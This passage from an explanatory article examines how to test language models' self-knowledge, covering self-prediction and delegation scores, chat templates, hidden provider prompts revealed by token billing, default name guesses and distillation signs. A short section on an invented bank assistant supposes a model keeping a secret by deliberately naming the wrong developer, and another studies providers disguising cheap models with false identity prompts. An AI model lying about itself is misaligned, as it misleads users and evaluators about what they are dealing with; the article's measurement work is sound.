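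The researchers warn against comparing raw scores on these tasks. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". They therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based only on how often each outcome occurs for that model. A score of 0 then means the model did no better than the rule. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

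### Answering a question or passing it on

All these tests rely on what a model says about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead borrows a method from research on animals, which can't report on themselves but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In its Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, trying to get as many right answers as possible for the team. Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on similar questions.

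The answer key comes from an earlier test in which the model answered every question alone. Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. A model that can judge its own ability should answer the questions it got right on that test and pass on the others.

Counting the team's correct answers is an imperfect way to score this. Suppose that two models each get 50 out of 100 questions right alone, that their own answers stay the same when they work with a teammate, and that the teammate gets half of any questions right. One model hands the teammate ten questions, all of which it would have got wrong. The other hands over fifty, of which it would have got thirty wrong. Both teams score 55, even though the second model handed over twenty questions it would have got right and the first handed over none.

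*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, uses a correlation to deal with this:

(a·d − b·c) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

Here a and b are the numbers of kept questions that the model had answered correctly and incorrectly on the earlier test, and c and d are the same counts for the questions it passed on. Perfect self-knowledge gives 1 and random choices give 0. The first invented model scores 0.33 and the second 0.20. When the interim report counted correct answers, eight of 11 real models gained from delegating on the science questions, but only two did on the factual ones. With the correlation, most models showed some self-knowledge on both sets, but none scored above 0.32. Several had done badly on the simpler measure because they passed on too many or too few questions.

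A model can also do well by passing on questions that look difficult to anyone. After Ackerman removed the effects of length, subject and human ratings of difficulty, many models still showed a correlation between the questions they had got right on an earlier test and those they kept rather than passed during the game. The correlation was weak, at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. This may be partly because the key came from the earlier test. When models answered a question during the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones, so a model may have been right to keep a question it had previously failed but could now answer.

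### The settings that belong in the key

A model's success rate depends on the settings it is run under, so the key for a performance question must include them. The tester replaces k(q, m) with r(q, m, s), the measured rate at which model m solves task q under settings s.

One such setting is temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At temperature 0, a model almost always gives its most probable reply. It may then always or never solve a task that it solves 60% of the time at a higher temperature, so a prediction of 0.6 would no longer match the key. Ackerman used temperature 0 for all the short-answer questions. On multiple-choice questions, he took the most common of several replies from some models and the most probable reply from others, depending on what their providers made available. Temperature may have little effect on an average over many tasks.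 Zeng and colleagues tried several temperatures with Llama-3.1-8B and found little change in its overall score.

The number of tool calls allowed matters for longer tasks. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models up to 70 calls to repair a piece of software and asked for a new prediction after each call. They chose a limit that the models would rarely reach. With a limit of five, the same models would presumably have solved fewer tasks, and the same predictions would have looked more overconfident.

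Reasoning effort affects both the key and the prediction. A model that can reason privately before it replies may solve a short task while it is meant to be estimating its chances, so Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for the Python tasks. Their measurements therefore apply to those models without reasoning, which is not how most people use them. A tester also can't assume that more reasoning improves self-knowledge, because in Zeng and colleagues' tests, switching reasoning on raised the scores of some model families and lowered those of others.

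A model's weights can change during a study. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples labelled only with whether it could solve each mathematics question. Afterwards the model retained 13.3% of its original performance on mathematics, so many of the labels it had learned were now false. A different method, which rewarded correct self-assessments, left its performance intact. The researchers measured a new key for each trained model. Had they kept the original key, the first method would have looked much better than it was.

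The model also needs to know which settings the question is about. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked about "a single attempt" without mentioning that reasoning would be off. A model that gave its chances with reasoning on would have seemed overconfident even if its estimate was accurate for that setting. This can't explain the whole result, because models with no reasoning mode were overconfident too, and for the contracts, the researchers told the models there would be no chain of thought. A fair performance question specifies the number of attempts, the tools and whether the model may reason first, and the tester measures the key under those same conditions.

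## What a model knows and what its prompt tells it

The text that a model receives with a question can change its score as much as tools or reasoning settings can. A model that correctly replies "I am Claude Haiku 4.5" may have learned its name in training or read it in its system prompt. Both replies earn the same mark, but only a model that learned its name can still give it without that prompt.

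In the score formula, the model's answer a(q, m) becomes a(q, m, c), where c is the context, or everything the model receives besides the question. The answer key for most questions, including who developed the model, stays the same when c changes. The exceptions are questions about the session, such as which tools the model has.

### The same weights in an app and through an API

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its website and phone apps. The prompt in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, includes the sentence "This iteration of Claude is Claude Fable 5.1" and gives the exact identifiers of four recent models. In October 2025, Anthropic noted in its documentation that updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, where callers write their own system prompt or send none.

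Suppose a tester asks a model for its name, developer, exact version, knowledge cutoff and today's date, and the model has learned only its name and developer. It would score 40% through the API without a system prompt, but could score 100% in an app whose prompt contains all five answers. A tester who compared one company's app with another company's API would mostly be measuring the difference in prompts.

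Supplied answers can also be wrong. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the end of January 2025 as its reliable knowledge cutoff, but the company's list of models says February 2025. If the answer key used the date from that list, Haiku would lose a mark for giving the date in its prompt. The prompt for Fable 5.1 names Claude Opus 5 as the most recent Opus model, which stopped being true when Opus 5.5 came out.

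A model can learn facts about itself in training as well as from its prompt. For example, a developer can settle on a name early and include it in the last stages of training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models come without a default system prompt but can still accurately identify their creator, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025). Liang (2025), in *The Identity Crisis*, a blog post from a company that sells evaluation software, argues that a model can only get its name from a prompt, because developers choose the final name after training. This goes too far for names, but it is more convincing for version numbers and cutoff dates, which developers may settle late.

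### What "no system prompt" means for different models

A tester who sends a question without a system prompt may assume that the model receives only the question. Whether that is true depends partly on the model's chat template:

| Model | What the official template adds by default | What happens if the caller sends a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | The name Qwen and the developer, Alibaba Cloud | The caller's text replaces it |
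| Qwen3 | No system message | The model gets only the caller's text |
| Llama 3.1 | A knowledge cutoff and a date | Both lines stay, followed by the caller's text |
| gpt-oss | The name ChatGPT, the developer, a cutoff and a date | All of it stays, in a separate message |

The default system message for Qwen2.5, which Hugging Face reproduces, begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." Qwen's *Key Concepts* confirms that models from Qwen3 onwards have no default system message. If a tester asks a model of each generation "Who are you?" without supplying one, and both answer correctly, the older model may only have repeated its input, while the newer one must have learned the answer, provided that the host added nothing either.

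For Llama 3.1, Meta documents a format that gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff, followed by today's date. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a user, rstaruch, asked whether these lines were intentional. A Meta representative said yes and explained that a newer model fills in the current date automatically. Other users disagreed, and one reported in November that the template still gave the date as July 26, 2024. A model that read this line correctly would get today's date wrong by more than three months.

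Templates can change after a model's release. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, another user, yuchenlin, compared two versions of a Llama template and found that an update had added the lines giving the cutoff date and today's date. Testers who downloaded the model before the update had the same weights as those who downloaded it afterward, but the two groups sent the model different text. Hosts can edit the lines too. In *Update chat_template.jinja*, baseten-admin, an account apparently run by the hosting company Baseten, proposed a template in Llama's format with a cutoff of January 2024. A model that repeated that date would be marked wrong under a key based on Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1.

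OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are the hardest to test without the prompt supplying the answers. OpenAI's format guide specifies a system message that should always identify the model as "ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". What most people call the system prompt goes into a separate "developer message" with lower priority, so a tester who sends "You are a helpful assistant" leaves the name, cutoff and date in the system message unchanged. A version key that accepts only "gpt-oss-20b" would also mark a gpt-oss model wrong for calling itself ChatGPT, even though that answer follows OpenAI's format.

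Copies of the same model can have different templates. In *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, a user ran the same conversation through OpenAI's template for gpt-oss-20b and the template in a repackaged copy of the model, and got two different inputs. Saving the full text that the template produces is therefore safer than noting "no system prompt". Testers who run a model on their own computer can print this text before sending it.

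### How token counts reveal added text

Testers can't print the input to a hosted model, but they can check the bill. Providers charge for every input token, and any text they add costs them something to process, so it normally appears in the count. The surplus is

surplus = tokens billed − tokens expected for the message and the official template

Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter, without a system prompt:

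| Model | Input tokens billed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

Models divide text into tokens differently, so GPT-4o's count is only a rough guide to what the others' counts should be. But no ordinary method would turn a four-word question into 1,247 tokens. Grok 4.7's count was 1,235 tokens higher than GPT-4o's for every message Parikh tried. From the second call on, 1,152 of the input tokens came from a cache of text the provider had already processed, so the added text was the same each time. Parikh couldn't read it, and nobody outside the companies involved can say whether it includes the model's name.

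When an endpoint bills more tokens than expected, sending messages of different lengths helps to explain the surplus. If the surplus stays the same, the provider is probably adding fixed text. If it varies, the model may divide text into tokens differently from the one advertised. For three messages, the endpoint that sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, while a real Maverick endpoint billed 15, 40 and 21. The surpluses of 5, 3 and 3 came from the different model, not from added text.

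However, a token count can miss added text. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date both times Parikh asked, although the question was billed as only 11 tokens. It was also billed as 11 tokens for GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models, which did not give the correct date. Luck is a poor explanation for the correct answers, because even a model that had the right month and picked the day at random would be right both times only about once in 900 tries. The date must have reached these models in unbilled text or through some other channel, so the billed surplus is a lower bound on what a provider has added.

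The comparison has other limits. For open-weight models, Parikh used the most common count among a model's other hosts as the expected figure, so the comparison misses any text that most hosts add. A host could also leave out ten tokens of the official template and add ten of its own, and the count would stay the same. Even when there is a surplus, it gives only the length of the added text, not its content.

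Asking the model what instructions it has received is even less reliable, because models invent them. One endpoint that Parikh tested, labelled DeepSeek V4 Flash, listed "You are a large language model, trained by Google" while reasoning about its instructions, but its replies named DeepSeek. Parikh treats the reasoning as weak evidence on its own.

### How common added text is

In the study that introduced AgentProv, Wang and colleagues compared the number of tokens billed at 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the number they calculated from the official templates. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, but these included some that billed fewer tokens than expected and some whose count changed between identical calls, so 44% is not the share with hidden prompts. Only nine endpoints had a constant surplus, and at five of those the surplus was a single token, too short to give a model's name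 and developer.

The largest constant surplus was 25 tokens, at an endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B, and it may have come from Meta's template rather than a hidden prompt. Wang and colleagues had removed Llama's cutoff and date lines from the expected count because hosts may legitimately leave them out, so a host that followed the full template would show a surplus. The two lines and the markers around them come to about 25 tokens, and Parikh found the same surplus at three endpoints for Llama 3.3 70B. If this explanation is right, the added text gives a cutoff and a date but no name.

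According to Liang, OpenRouter began adding a default message with the model's name to every request in 2025, after users complained that models were confused about who they were. Parikh's bill of 12 tokens for GPT-4o leaves little room for such a message, so by October 2026 OpenRouter had probably stopped adding it or was not charging for it.

Two surveys of what models on OpenRouter call themselves tried to exclude hosts that add hidden system prompts. The first tested 102 models and left out 25 others, including Grok 4 and the gpt-oss models, because every available host appeared to add one. The second started with 238 models and kept the 180 that had at least one host without added tokens. To check a host, the surveyors sent "hi" and rejected the host if it billed more than ten tokens, including those from the template. The surveyors also ran ten open-weight models themselves and used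 one fixed host for each of the others.

Screening makes the results easier to interpret, but it can reject text that belongs to the official template. OpenAI's system message for gpt-oss is much longer than ten tokens, so the "hidden prompt" that led the first survey to exclude those models was probably text that OpenAI publishes and recommends. A host that followed Meta's template for Llama 3.1 would fail the second survey's check, while one that dropped the date lines could pass. GPT-5 would probably pass too, even though the date somehow reached it in Parikh's test.

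The second survey also compared hosts that had passed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names about equally often through Anthropic's API, through OpenRouter's route to Anthropic and through Amazon. It did so significantly more often through Google's cloud service (p < 0.01). Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such increase there. The cause could be unbilled text, different serving settings or luck. If the surveyors made six comparisons and the hosts were identical, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.01 would be about 6%.

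### Four prompts for the same question

Screening can't establish whether a model learned its name, because some added text is invisible. A tester can learn more by asking the same question under four conditions. The first has no system prompt, the second has a neutral one, the third states the model's true identity and the fourth states a false one. The table shows invented results for three invented models, each asked for its name and developer 200 times per condition:

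| System prompt | Heron: correct | Tern: correct | Plover: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 30% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| The model's true name and developer | 98% | 97% | 50% |
| "You are Osprey, developed by Northgate." | 70% | 2% | 25% |

In the last condition, Heron calls itself Osprey in 27% of replies, Tern in 96% and Plover in 20%.

With no system prompt, Tern scores slightly higher than Heron on questions about its identity. With the neutral prompt, Tern's score falls by 75 points and Heron's by only two, which could be due to chance. Tern's score probably falls because its template supplies its name by default and the neutral prompt replaces that text, as with Qwen2.5.

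The billed token count can help confirm whether a neutral system prompt has replaced text that the host added. Adding the prompt should raise the count by the length of the prompt and its markers, and a smaller rise means that the prompt has replaced something. Parikh saw this at an endpoint for Kimi K2.5, which billed 19 more tokens than other hosts when the request had no system prompt and one more when it had one. At two other endpoints, labelled Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, surpluses of 12 and 79 tokens remained with a system prompt. A neutral prompt therefore removes added text at some endpoints but not at others.

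Without such a check, a small difference between the first two conditions is hard to interpret, because even a neutral prompt changes how models behave. Adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered the accuracy of Parikh's identification method from 90% to 82% with 20 one-word questions asked twice.

Stating the true identity measures how well a model uses information about itself. Heron gains 8 points over the neutral prompt and Tern gains 77, but Heron had only 10 points left to gain. A fairer measure is the share of errors that the statement removes. If U is the score with the neutral prompt and T the score with the true identity, this share is

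(T − U) / (1 − U)

The figure is 0.80 for Heron, 0.96 for Tern and 0.29 for Plover. Plover rarely identifies itself correctly and often fails to use the answer when the prompt supplies it.

Putting a false identity in the prompt shows how easily the prompt overrides what a model has learned. Heron still gives its true name and developer in 70% of replies, so it must have learned them. Tern calls itself Osprey almost as often as it gives its own name when the prompt contains the true one, so its 97% in the third condition shows only that it repeats the prompt.

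The tester should make the true and false statements alike in length and form, and should choose a false name that the model rarely gives with the neutral prompt. Suppose Plover claims to be ChatGPT in 30% of replies with the false prompt "You are ChatGPT" and in 25% with the neutral prompt. The false statement then accounts for only five percentage points. A made-up name such as Osprey avoids this problem.

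The four conditions don't mean the same thing for gpt-oss as for other models. OpenAI says the system message overrides the developer message when they conflict. If a tester writes "You are Osprey" in the developer message, the official system message still identifies the model as ChatGPT, so a reply of "ChatGPT" could come from training or from that message. The tester could delete the identity from the system message, but OpenAI recommends following the format closely for the best performance.

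### An experiment with a false identity

Wang and colleagues stated a false identity for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a dishonest provider could disguise a cheap model with a prompt, so they told GPT-4o mini that it was GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 mini that it was GPT-5.4. They then measured how far each small model's choices of tools were from those of the model it was supposed to be. A smaller distance would mean a better imitation:

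| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o mini as GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 mini as GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt at imitation | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| The false identity | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| The larger model's typical tool choices as well | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Examples of its choices as well | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| *The larger model itself, for comparison* | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The distances are in units of 10⁻⁵. The false identity made almost no difference, and the additional information moved the small models further from their targets. Wang and colleagues scored the models' tool choices, not the names they gave themselves, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o mini would have called itself GPT-4o. But they are a reason not to read too much into it when a model adopts a false name, because its other behaviour may stay the same.

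### When the prompt restricts the answer

Some prompts give a model a character or forbid it to reveal which model it is. Many products legitimately use such instructions, and OpenAI tells developers who want to change a gpt-oss model's identity to do so in the developer message. But a tester who ignores these instructions will conclude that a model doesn't know the answer when it is only following its prompt.

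Suppose the invented bank from earlier runs its assistant, Penny, on Google's Gemma 4 and adds the instruction "Do not reveal which company's model you run on." A customer asks Penny which company developed the underlying model:

| Reply | Does it keep the secret? | What it suggests about the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't share that." | Yes | Nothing either way |
| "I don't know." | Yes | Ignorance, or a false excuse |
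| "Google." | No | It probably has the answer |
| "OpenAI." | Yes, but by giving a false answer | Ignorance, a mistake or a deliberate lie |

A model instructed to withhold an answer can reply "I can't share that" whether or not it knows the answer. The bank can test what the model knows by removing the instruction and asking again. Suppose the model then answers "Google" in 88% of 200 replies. With the instruction, it answers "Google" in 3%, gives a wrong company in 2% and declines in 95%. Marking refusals wrong would give a score of 3% with the instruction, while excluding them would give 60%, based on only ten replies. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model knows, so the tester should use the 88% and report the refusals separately. An outside tester who can't remove the instruction should leave the question unscored for that product.

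A model can answer "I don't know" because it was instructed to. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic instructs the model to say it doesn't know when users ask how many messages they can send or what Claude costs, and to refer them to the company's support site. The answer may well be true, since prices and limits change, but the model could give it even if it had learned the figures in training.

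A persona doesn't necessarily require a model to hide which model it is. If the bank's prompt is only "You are Penny", then "I'm Penny, and I run on Google's Gemma 4" is consistent with it. The tester should ask for the character's name and the model's name in separate questions, because a reply of just "Penny" doesn't show whether the model could also have named Gemma 4.

### Whether reading the prompt counts as self-knowledge

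There is a good case for counting answers supplied in the prompt as knowledge, rather than removing them as contamination. People learn their blood group from a laboratory report, and we still say they know it. Anthropic uses system prompts partly to supply current information such as the date, which no model could learn in training. An assistant that correctly gives its version from the prompt is also more useful to users than one that ignores the prompt and guesses.

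A model can answer some questions about itself only from its prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model and differ in their safety measures and in who can use them. If the weights are identical, the model cannot determine from them which name applies to a given conversation. If a test removed all supplied text, the model could not answer that question from its training.

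The two kinds of score are useful for different decisions. Someone who wants to know whether training gave a model a stable identity, or whether one developer trained on another's output, needs learned answers and should remove as much added context as possible. Someone choosing an assistant for customers should test it with the prompt those customers will get. A score that mixes the two is unreliable for either purpose, because a rise could come from new weights or from one more sentence in the prompt.

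Reading a prompt well also takes more than copying a name. The prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a warning that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that claim to come from a different model may be accurate. A tester could supply a conversation in which an earlier reply says "I am Claude Opus 5", then ask Fable 5.1 which model it is and whether that reply was a mistake. The best answer gives the name from the prompt and adds that the earlier reply may be accurate, since another model could have written it.

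## Correct answers that any model might guess

A model can identify itself correctly even if neither its training nor its prompt specified who it is. Suppose that OpenAI and an invented company, Northgate, each build an assistant and forget to train it on its own name. Both assistants were trained on a large part of the web, where most pages about AI assistants discuss ChatGPT. When a tester asks who they are, each replies "ChatGPT" 40% of the time. With per-model answer keys, the OpenAI model scores 40% and the Northgate model scores 0%, although there is no difference in their self-knowledge.

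Models with no specific information about themselves tend to answer "ChatGPT" by default. This shared default raises scores only for models whose answer key it matches, whereas picking names at random would help every developer's models about equally.

### Which names models fall back on

The larger of the two OpenRouter surveys that screened out hidden prompts covered 190 models in 2026. The surveyors wrote eight short prompts, such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", and gave each one to every model five times in each of eight languages, for 320 answers per model. They counted a name as wrong if it did not match the model's official family name. About 8% of all answers gave a wrong name, usually ChatGPT or Claude.

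A minority of models produced most of these errors. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, so the worse half must have averaged about 15%. Some of these models usually gave the same wrong name. When Kimi K2 and two later versions gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but these were spread over more than a dozen identities, and the most common accounted for less than half. A default name can raise a score a lot if it matches the key, whereas scattered guesses rarely match any key.

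About 60% of the 190 models gave a wrong name at least once. In the earlier survey of 102 models, which used English and Chinese prompts, the figure was just over a third. (The write-up gives both 36 and 38 models. The second number fits its statement that the other 64 always identified themselves correctly.) The increase doesn't mean that models had become more confused, because the earlier surveyors sent only 56 requests to each model. If a model gives a wrong name in 0.5% of its answers, the chance of catching it at least once is

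1 − 0.995⁵⁶ ≈ 0.24 with 56 answers, and 1 − 0.995³²⁰ ≈ 0.80 with 320.

The earlier survey is more useful for its individual rates, which ranged from zero for most models to 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale.

ZenMux, a company that routes requests to many developers' models, has newer results in its *Data Explorer*, which cover 48 models, ten languages and 50,700 answers. The models named their own developer in 84.5% of answers and another developer in 8.2%. In the rest, the models declined or described themselves only as an AI. Of the answers that named the wrong developer, 37% named OpenAI, 29% Anthropic and 13% Google.

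The default can change with the language of the question. In the 190-model survey, English prompts led to the fewest wrong names and Japanese prompts to the most. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. In the ZenMux results, it likewise named Anthropic every time in English but only 67.3% of the time in simplified Chinese. Tencent's hy3-preview did better in Chinese, naming Tencent in 98.2% of its simplified Chinese answers and 0.9% of its French ones. Across all of ZenMux's models, simplified Chinese had the highest rate of correct answers, ahead of English, possibly because more than half of the models come from Chinese developers. A tester measuring how often models guess a particular name therefore has to ask in the language of the test.

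### Models that have not learned a name

Developers usually build an assistant by training a base model only to continue text, then training it further to follow instructions. This second stage, called instruction tuning, is often when they teach the model who it is, so a base model should be closer to a model without specific information about itself.

Lee and colleagues tested both kinds with adversarial prompts written to make models give up their usual identity. Their strict score is the share of attempts in which a model falsely identified itself as another known model, such as Claude or GPT:

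| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation, or training on other models' output. But an instruction-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so tuning would not have undone any earlier training on ChatGPT's replies. Qwen2.5 72B's score still fell from 0.211 to zero after instruction tuning, more likely because the tuning taught the model a name, which replaced its default guess. The scores of two DeepSeek models fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, and its strict score was 0.29, against 0.25 for V3. Lee and colleagues suggest that the scores are similar because the additional training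 included little about identity.

These figures also suggest a good way to estimate how often a model would guess its own name. A tester could put the same questions to the model's base version, if the developer has published one, and count the correct answers. Lee and colleagues' scores can't provide that estimate because they count false claims rather than correct answers.

### Questions that suggest a name

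A tester who asks "Are you Qwen?" supplies the name, so the model only has to agree. If a Qwen model says yes, it may know its name or just say yes to any such question.

The survey of 190 models measured this tendency with invented names. It asked each model "Are you X?" in English and Chinese for ten real assistants, leaving out the model's own family, and for three that do not exist: Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. No model can have learned from its training text that it is Solace, so how often it says yes to the invented names measures its general willingness to agree. If a model says yes to "Are you Claude?" 30% of the time and to the invented names 25% of the time, only five percentage points are specific to Claude.

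The most widely accepted real name was Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost no model agreed that it was Mistral or Llama. The order was different for open questions, where ChatGPT and Claude led, so a guessing rate measured with "Who are you?" is the wrong one for correcting scores on "Are you Qwen?".

Some questions assume a false name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's models which version of Claude they were. GPT-4o consistently replied that it was not Claude. Through the API, chatgpt-4o-latest, supposedly the same model, was often confused about its identity. Both models were easier to persuade that they were Claude than that they were any other model. The researchers think the models may have accepted the name more readily because they preferred Claude. An invented name would help here too. If a model also answers "Which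 version of Solace are you?" with a version number, its answer about Claude is weak evidence of anything specific to Claude.

Names elsewhere in a prompt can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues calculated a "hard score" that counts a false claim only if the prompt contained no identity-related keywords. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.25 on the strict measure to 0.07 on the hard one, so most of its false claims followed prompts that contained such keywords. Part of the drop may reflect how common those keywords were in the prompts.

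### Guesses about who wrote a text

Default guesses also distort tests that ask a model to recognise its own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 2,000 texts, half about 100 words long and half about 500. Each model then chose the author of every text from a list of the ten. Four of the ten were GPT or Claude models, so a model guessing at random would have named one of them 40% of the time. The models named one for 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones.

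Overall accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about what random guessing would give. But GPT-4.1 always named itself as the author, so a test using only its own texts would have given it a perfect score without showing that it recognised them. Other models also named GPT-4.1 unusually often, whoever had written the text.

Bai and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" ten times. Most of them, nine in all, named the right family every time, while GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half its replies. A model can therefore give its own name correctly and still fall back on a default when a question requires more than the name. The reasoning some models wrote out before answering suggests why they chose GPT and Claude. They often ranked these families, along with Gemini, as the best, and credited them with well-written text. GPT-5 at one point dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name on the grounds that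 OpenAI had not released such a model.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model a simpler question, whether it had written the text itself. Since each model wrote a tenth of the texts, a model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Without the 90% figure for comparison, 82.1% might look like evidence of self-recognition.

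Newer models are much better at identifying authors, but their accuracy varies by developer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked leading models who had written each one, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for no more than 35% of the texts from the other eight companies. They usually mistook text by Kimi K3 for Claude's and text by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

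Accuracy this high can no longer be plain guessing, since a judge that always gave the same answer could not correctly identify texts from three companies. But some of the earlier bias toward a default answer may remain. If a judge labels nearly all of Claude's texts and most of Kimi's as "Claude", its accuracy on Claude's texts overstates how well it can tell the two apart.

### Subtracting what other models say

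One way to allow for default guesses is to measure how often other models give the answer that is correct for the model under test. This is the other-model baseline. In the notation of the answer key, the baseline for model m on question q is

b(q, m) = average over other models m′ of P[ a(q, m′) ∈ k(q, m) ]

where P is the probability that the model m′ gives an answer that m's key accepts. The average should leave out models for which the same answer is also true. Another OpenAI model that says "OpenAI" is not guessing wrongly, and including it would make GPT models look less informed merely because OpenAI has released many of them.

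The corrected score is the model's own rate of correct answers minus this baseline. Suppose that two invented models each name their developer correctly 60% of the time:

| Model | Correct answers | Other models giving the same answer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Tern | 60% | 0% | 60 points |

A popular default could explain many of Heron's answers, but not many of Tern's. This calculation is an illustration, not an established measure, though it resembles how Zeng and colleagues subtract a simple rule's score from the scores on their prediction tests.

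With the ZenMux results, one can work out the baseline for real developers. Models from other companies named OpenAI in 1,537 of their 44,400 answers, or 3.5%. The same calculation for four other developers gives:

| Developer | Its own models name it | Other companies' models name it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.0% | 3.5% | 89.5 points |
| Anthropic | 98.7% | 2.7% | 96.0 points |
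| Google | 100.0% | 1.1% | 98.9 points |
| Baidu | 100.0% | 0.01% | 100.0 points |
| inclusionAI | 30.4% | 0.0% | 30.4 points |

On this evidence, default guesses barely affect the scores for a direct question such as "Who are you?". InclusionAI's models score low because they usually gave no identity, and correcting for guessing would not change that. Default guesses affect scores more for base models, adversarial prompts and questions about authorship, where models fall back on them much more often.

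The small baselines are partly misleading, however, because most of the other models had learned their own names and didn't need to guess. The tester wants to know what an OpenAI model would say if it had *not* learned its name, and the best evidence comes from models that failed to identify themselves. When models from other companies did not name their own developer, they said "OpenAI" about a fifth of the time. Among only the replies that named a wrong developer, the figure was 37%. The baseline for OpenAI could therefore be 3.5%, about 20% or 37%, depending on which answers the tester counts.

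If a tester can estimate the rate g at which an uninformed model would guess correctly, there is a better formula than subtraction. Suppose a model uses real information about itself in a share k of its answers and guesses in the rest. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k) · g, and rearranging gives

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With g at 40%, Heron's 60% implies that it used real information in a third of its answers. Tern's 60% needs no adjustment. This formula gives any perfect model 100%, whereas subtraction would give a perfect model with Heron's baseline only 60 points. The formula still assumes that informed answers are always right and that the estimate of g is sound.

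The cap matters because many models have reached the maximum score. Sixteen of the 48 models in the ZenMux results named their developer correctly every time in all ten languages. Subtraction would rank these sixteen even though their answers were equally good. GPT-6.1 Sol would get 96.5 points and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 would get 100, only because models from other companies sometimes name OpenAI as their developer. A new version of either model couldn't improve on its perfect raw score, even if it could answer more questions about itself correctly. To tell these models apart, the tester would need harder questions, such as ones about the exact version or the date when the training text ends.

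The baseline depends heavily on which other models are included. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, claimed to come from OpenAI in 77.1% of its answers and produced half of all the false claims of coming from OpenAI in the ZenMux results. Without it, OpenAI's baseline falls from 3.5% to 1.8%. More than half of the 42 models from other companies never named OpenAI, so the median model's rate is zero. Adding three more versions of a model that calls itself ChatGPT will lower the corrected score of every OpenAI model, even though those models haven't changed. Averaging within each developer first reduces this effect, and publishing the rate for each model lets readers see where the baseline comes from.

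Other models also may not be independent of the model under test. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the ancestry of current models as heavily entangled. Suppose Heron can reliably identify itself, and four of ten other models learned from its replies to call themselves Heron too. The baseline rises to 40%, and subtracting it lowers Heron's score by 40 points because other companies copied Heron. The base version of Heron would be a better comparison, provided its training text did not already contain many of Heron's replies.

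### Whether a wrong name is a sign of copying

When a model calls itself Claude, people often suspect that its developer trained it on Claude's output. This is reasonable, because distillation can pass on a name. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The evidence is strongest when several signs agree. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude, as one would expect if their training data had included Claude's replies. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the judges also mistook the writing of the later Kimi K3 for Claude's, which is evidence that doesn't depend on names. Desai and colleagues think distillation may explain such mistakes but did not test it. Lee and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the company's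 open-weight Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. Different teacher models would explain this, but so could different web text in the training data.

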